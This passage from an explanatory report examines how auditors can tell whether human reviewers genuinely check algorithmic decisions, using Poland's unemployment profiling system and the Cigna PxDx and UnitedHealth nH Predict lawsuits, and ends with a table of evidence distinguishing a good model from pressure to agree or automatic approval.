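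The ministry also recorded that interviews took 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or about 20 seconds per question, and that 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. Counsellors used this time to collect the answers from which the algorithm calculated the profile, so they had little left to reconsider the result. They could do little to slow down, because each had an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes time and resources among the organisational conditions for effective oversight, and warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without enabling them to do it.

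The override rate understates the counsellors' influence, because they entered most of the answers themselves. One question offered 22 possible obstacles to finding work, and homelessness wasn't among them. For a homeless person, a counsellor might tick "too much competition" instead, or make sure that the person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic result. In such cases the decision matches the recommendation because the counsellor shaped the recommendation. To detect this, an auditor needs the change history of the answers, especially changes that someone made after seeing a profile.

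Counsellors also differed in how they used the profile. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that many treated the computer's answer as final, while others treated it as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. The 0.58% figure combines all of these counsellors.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system on procedural grounds related to data protection, and a later government withdrew it. No court decided how far counsellors had deferred to the system.

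### Disputed health insurance denials in the United States

In a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to deny payment for treatments that didn't match preset criteria. It alleges that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests without opening patient files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

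At that speed, 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports a further allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. Someone who spent 160 hours that month only on these claims would have had less than ten seconds for each. If these figures are right, the doctors can't have reviewed the files individually. But the figures wouldn't show how many denials were wrong, since a doctor who read the files might have rejected many of the same claims. To calculate an agreement rate, an auditor would also need to know how many PxDx-flagged claims the doctors approved.

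In its reply, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on benefit plans. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), he dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support them, but he gave permission to amend them. He also dismissed claims by three plaintiffs whose requests, Cigna said, had not gone through PxDx. Courthouse News explains that a judge at this stage decides whether a claim is plausible, not whether it is true. The case was still open in August 2026, when both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

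A lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, over nH Predict, an algorithm used in connection with post-hospital care, relies on appeals instead of decision times. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege more than 90% of claim denials were reversed on appeal, and that a judge ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over documents about the algorithm. Posts that circulated in September 2026 presented the allegation as a "90% error rate", according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026).

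A reversal rate can overstate the error rate among all denials, because the people who appeal may have the strongest cases. If an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 10 people appeal and 9 win, the reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has checked the other 990 denials. Reversals also don't show whether staff deferred to the algorithm. To find out, an auditor would need to know how often staff departed from its predictions, and what happened to the staff who did.

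### Reading the findings together

The table below lists four explanations for an agreement rate in the high nineties and the other findings that would support each. An auditor will rarely have all of this evidence, and more than one explanation can apply to the same office. Some of Poland's counsellors, for instance, seem to have felt pressure to agree, and others seem to have left the decision to the computer.

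Whether approvers merely follow the score is hardest to tell when the model is good, because agreement may then stay high even if the lender hides the score. The best way to distinguish following the score from independent judgement is to check how approvers respond when the score is wrong.

| Reading | Time and documents | Overrides | Decisions made without the score | Response to a clearly wrong score |
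|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | Approvers open the documents and take longer over longer files | Few, with reasons that the auditor can verify | Mostly match the model, even in hard cases | Approvers query or reject it |
| Easy caseload | Short times for most cases, longer for the hard ones | Concentrated in the hard cases | Match the model in easy cases, much less in hard ones | Approvers reject it in easy cases, where the file makes the answer obvious |
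| Pressure to agree | Approvers read the files, and their notes sometimes contradict their decisions | Few but usually right, and more frequent when overriding becomes easier | Match the model noticeably less often | Approvers notice the error, but many follow the score anyway |
| Automatic approval | Short times whatever the length of the file, with many documents unopened | Almost none, or unrelated to anything in the file | May match the model often or seldom, depending on how good it is | Approvers follow it without noticing |
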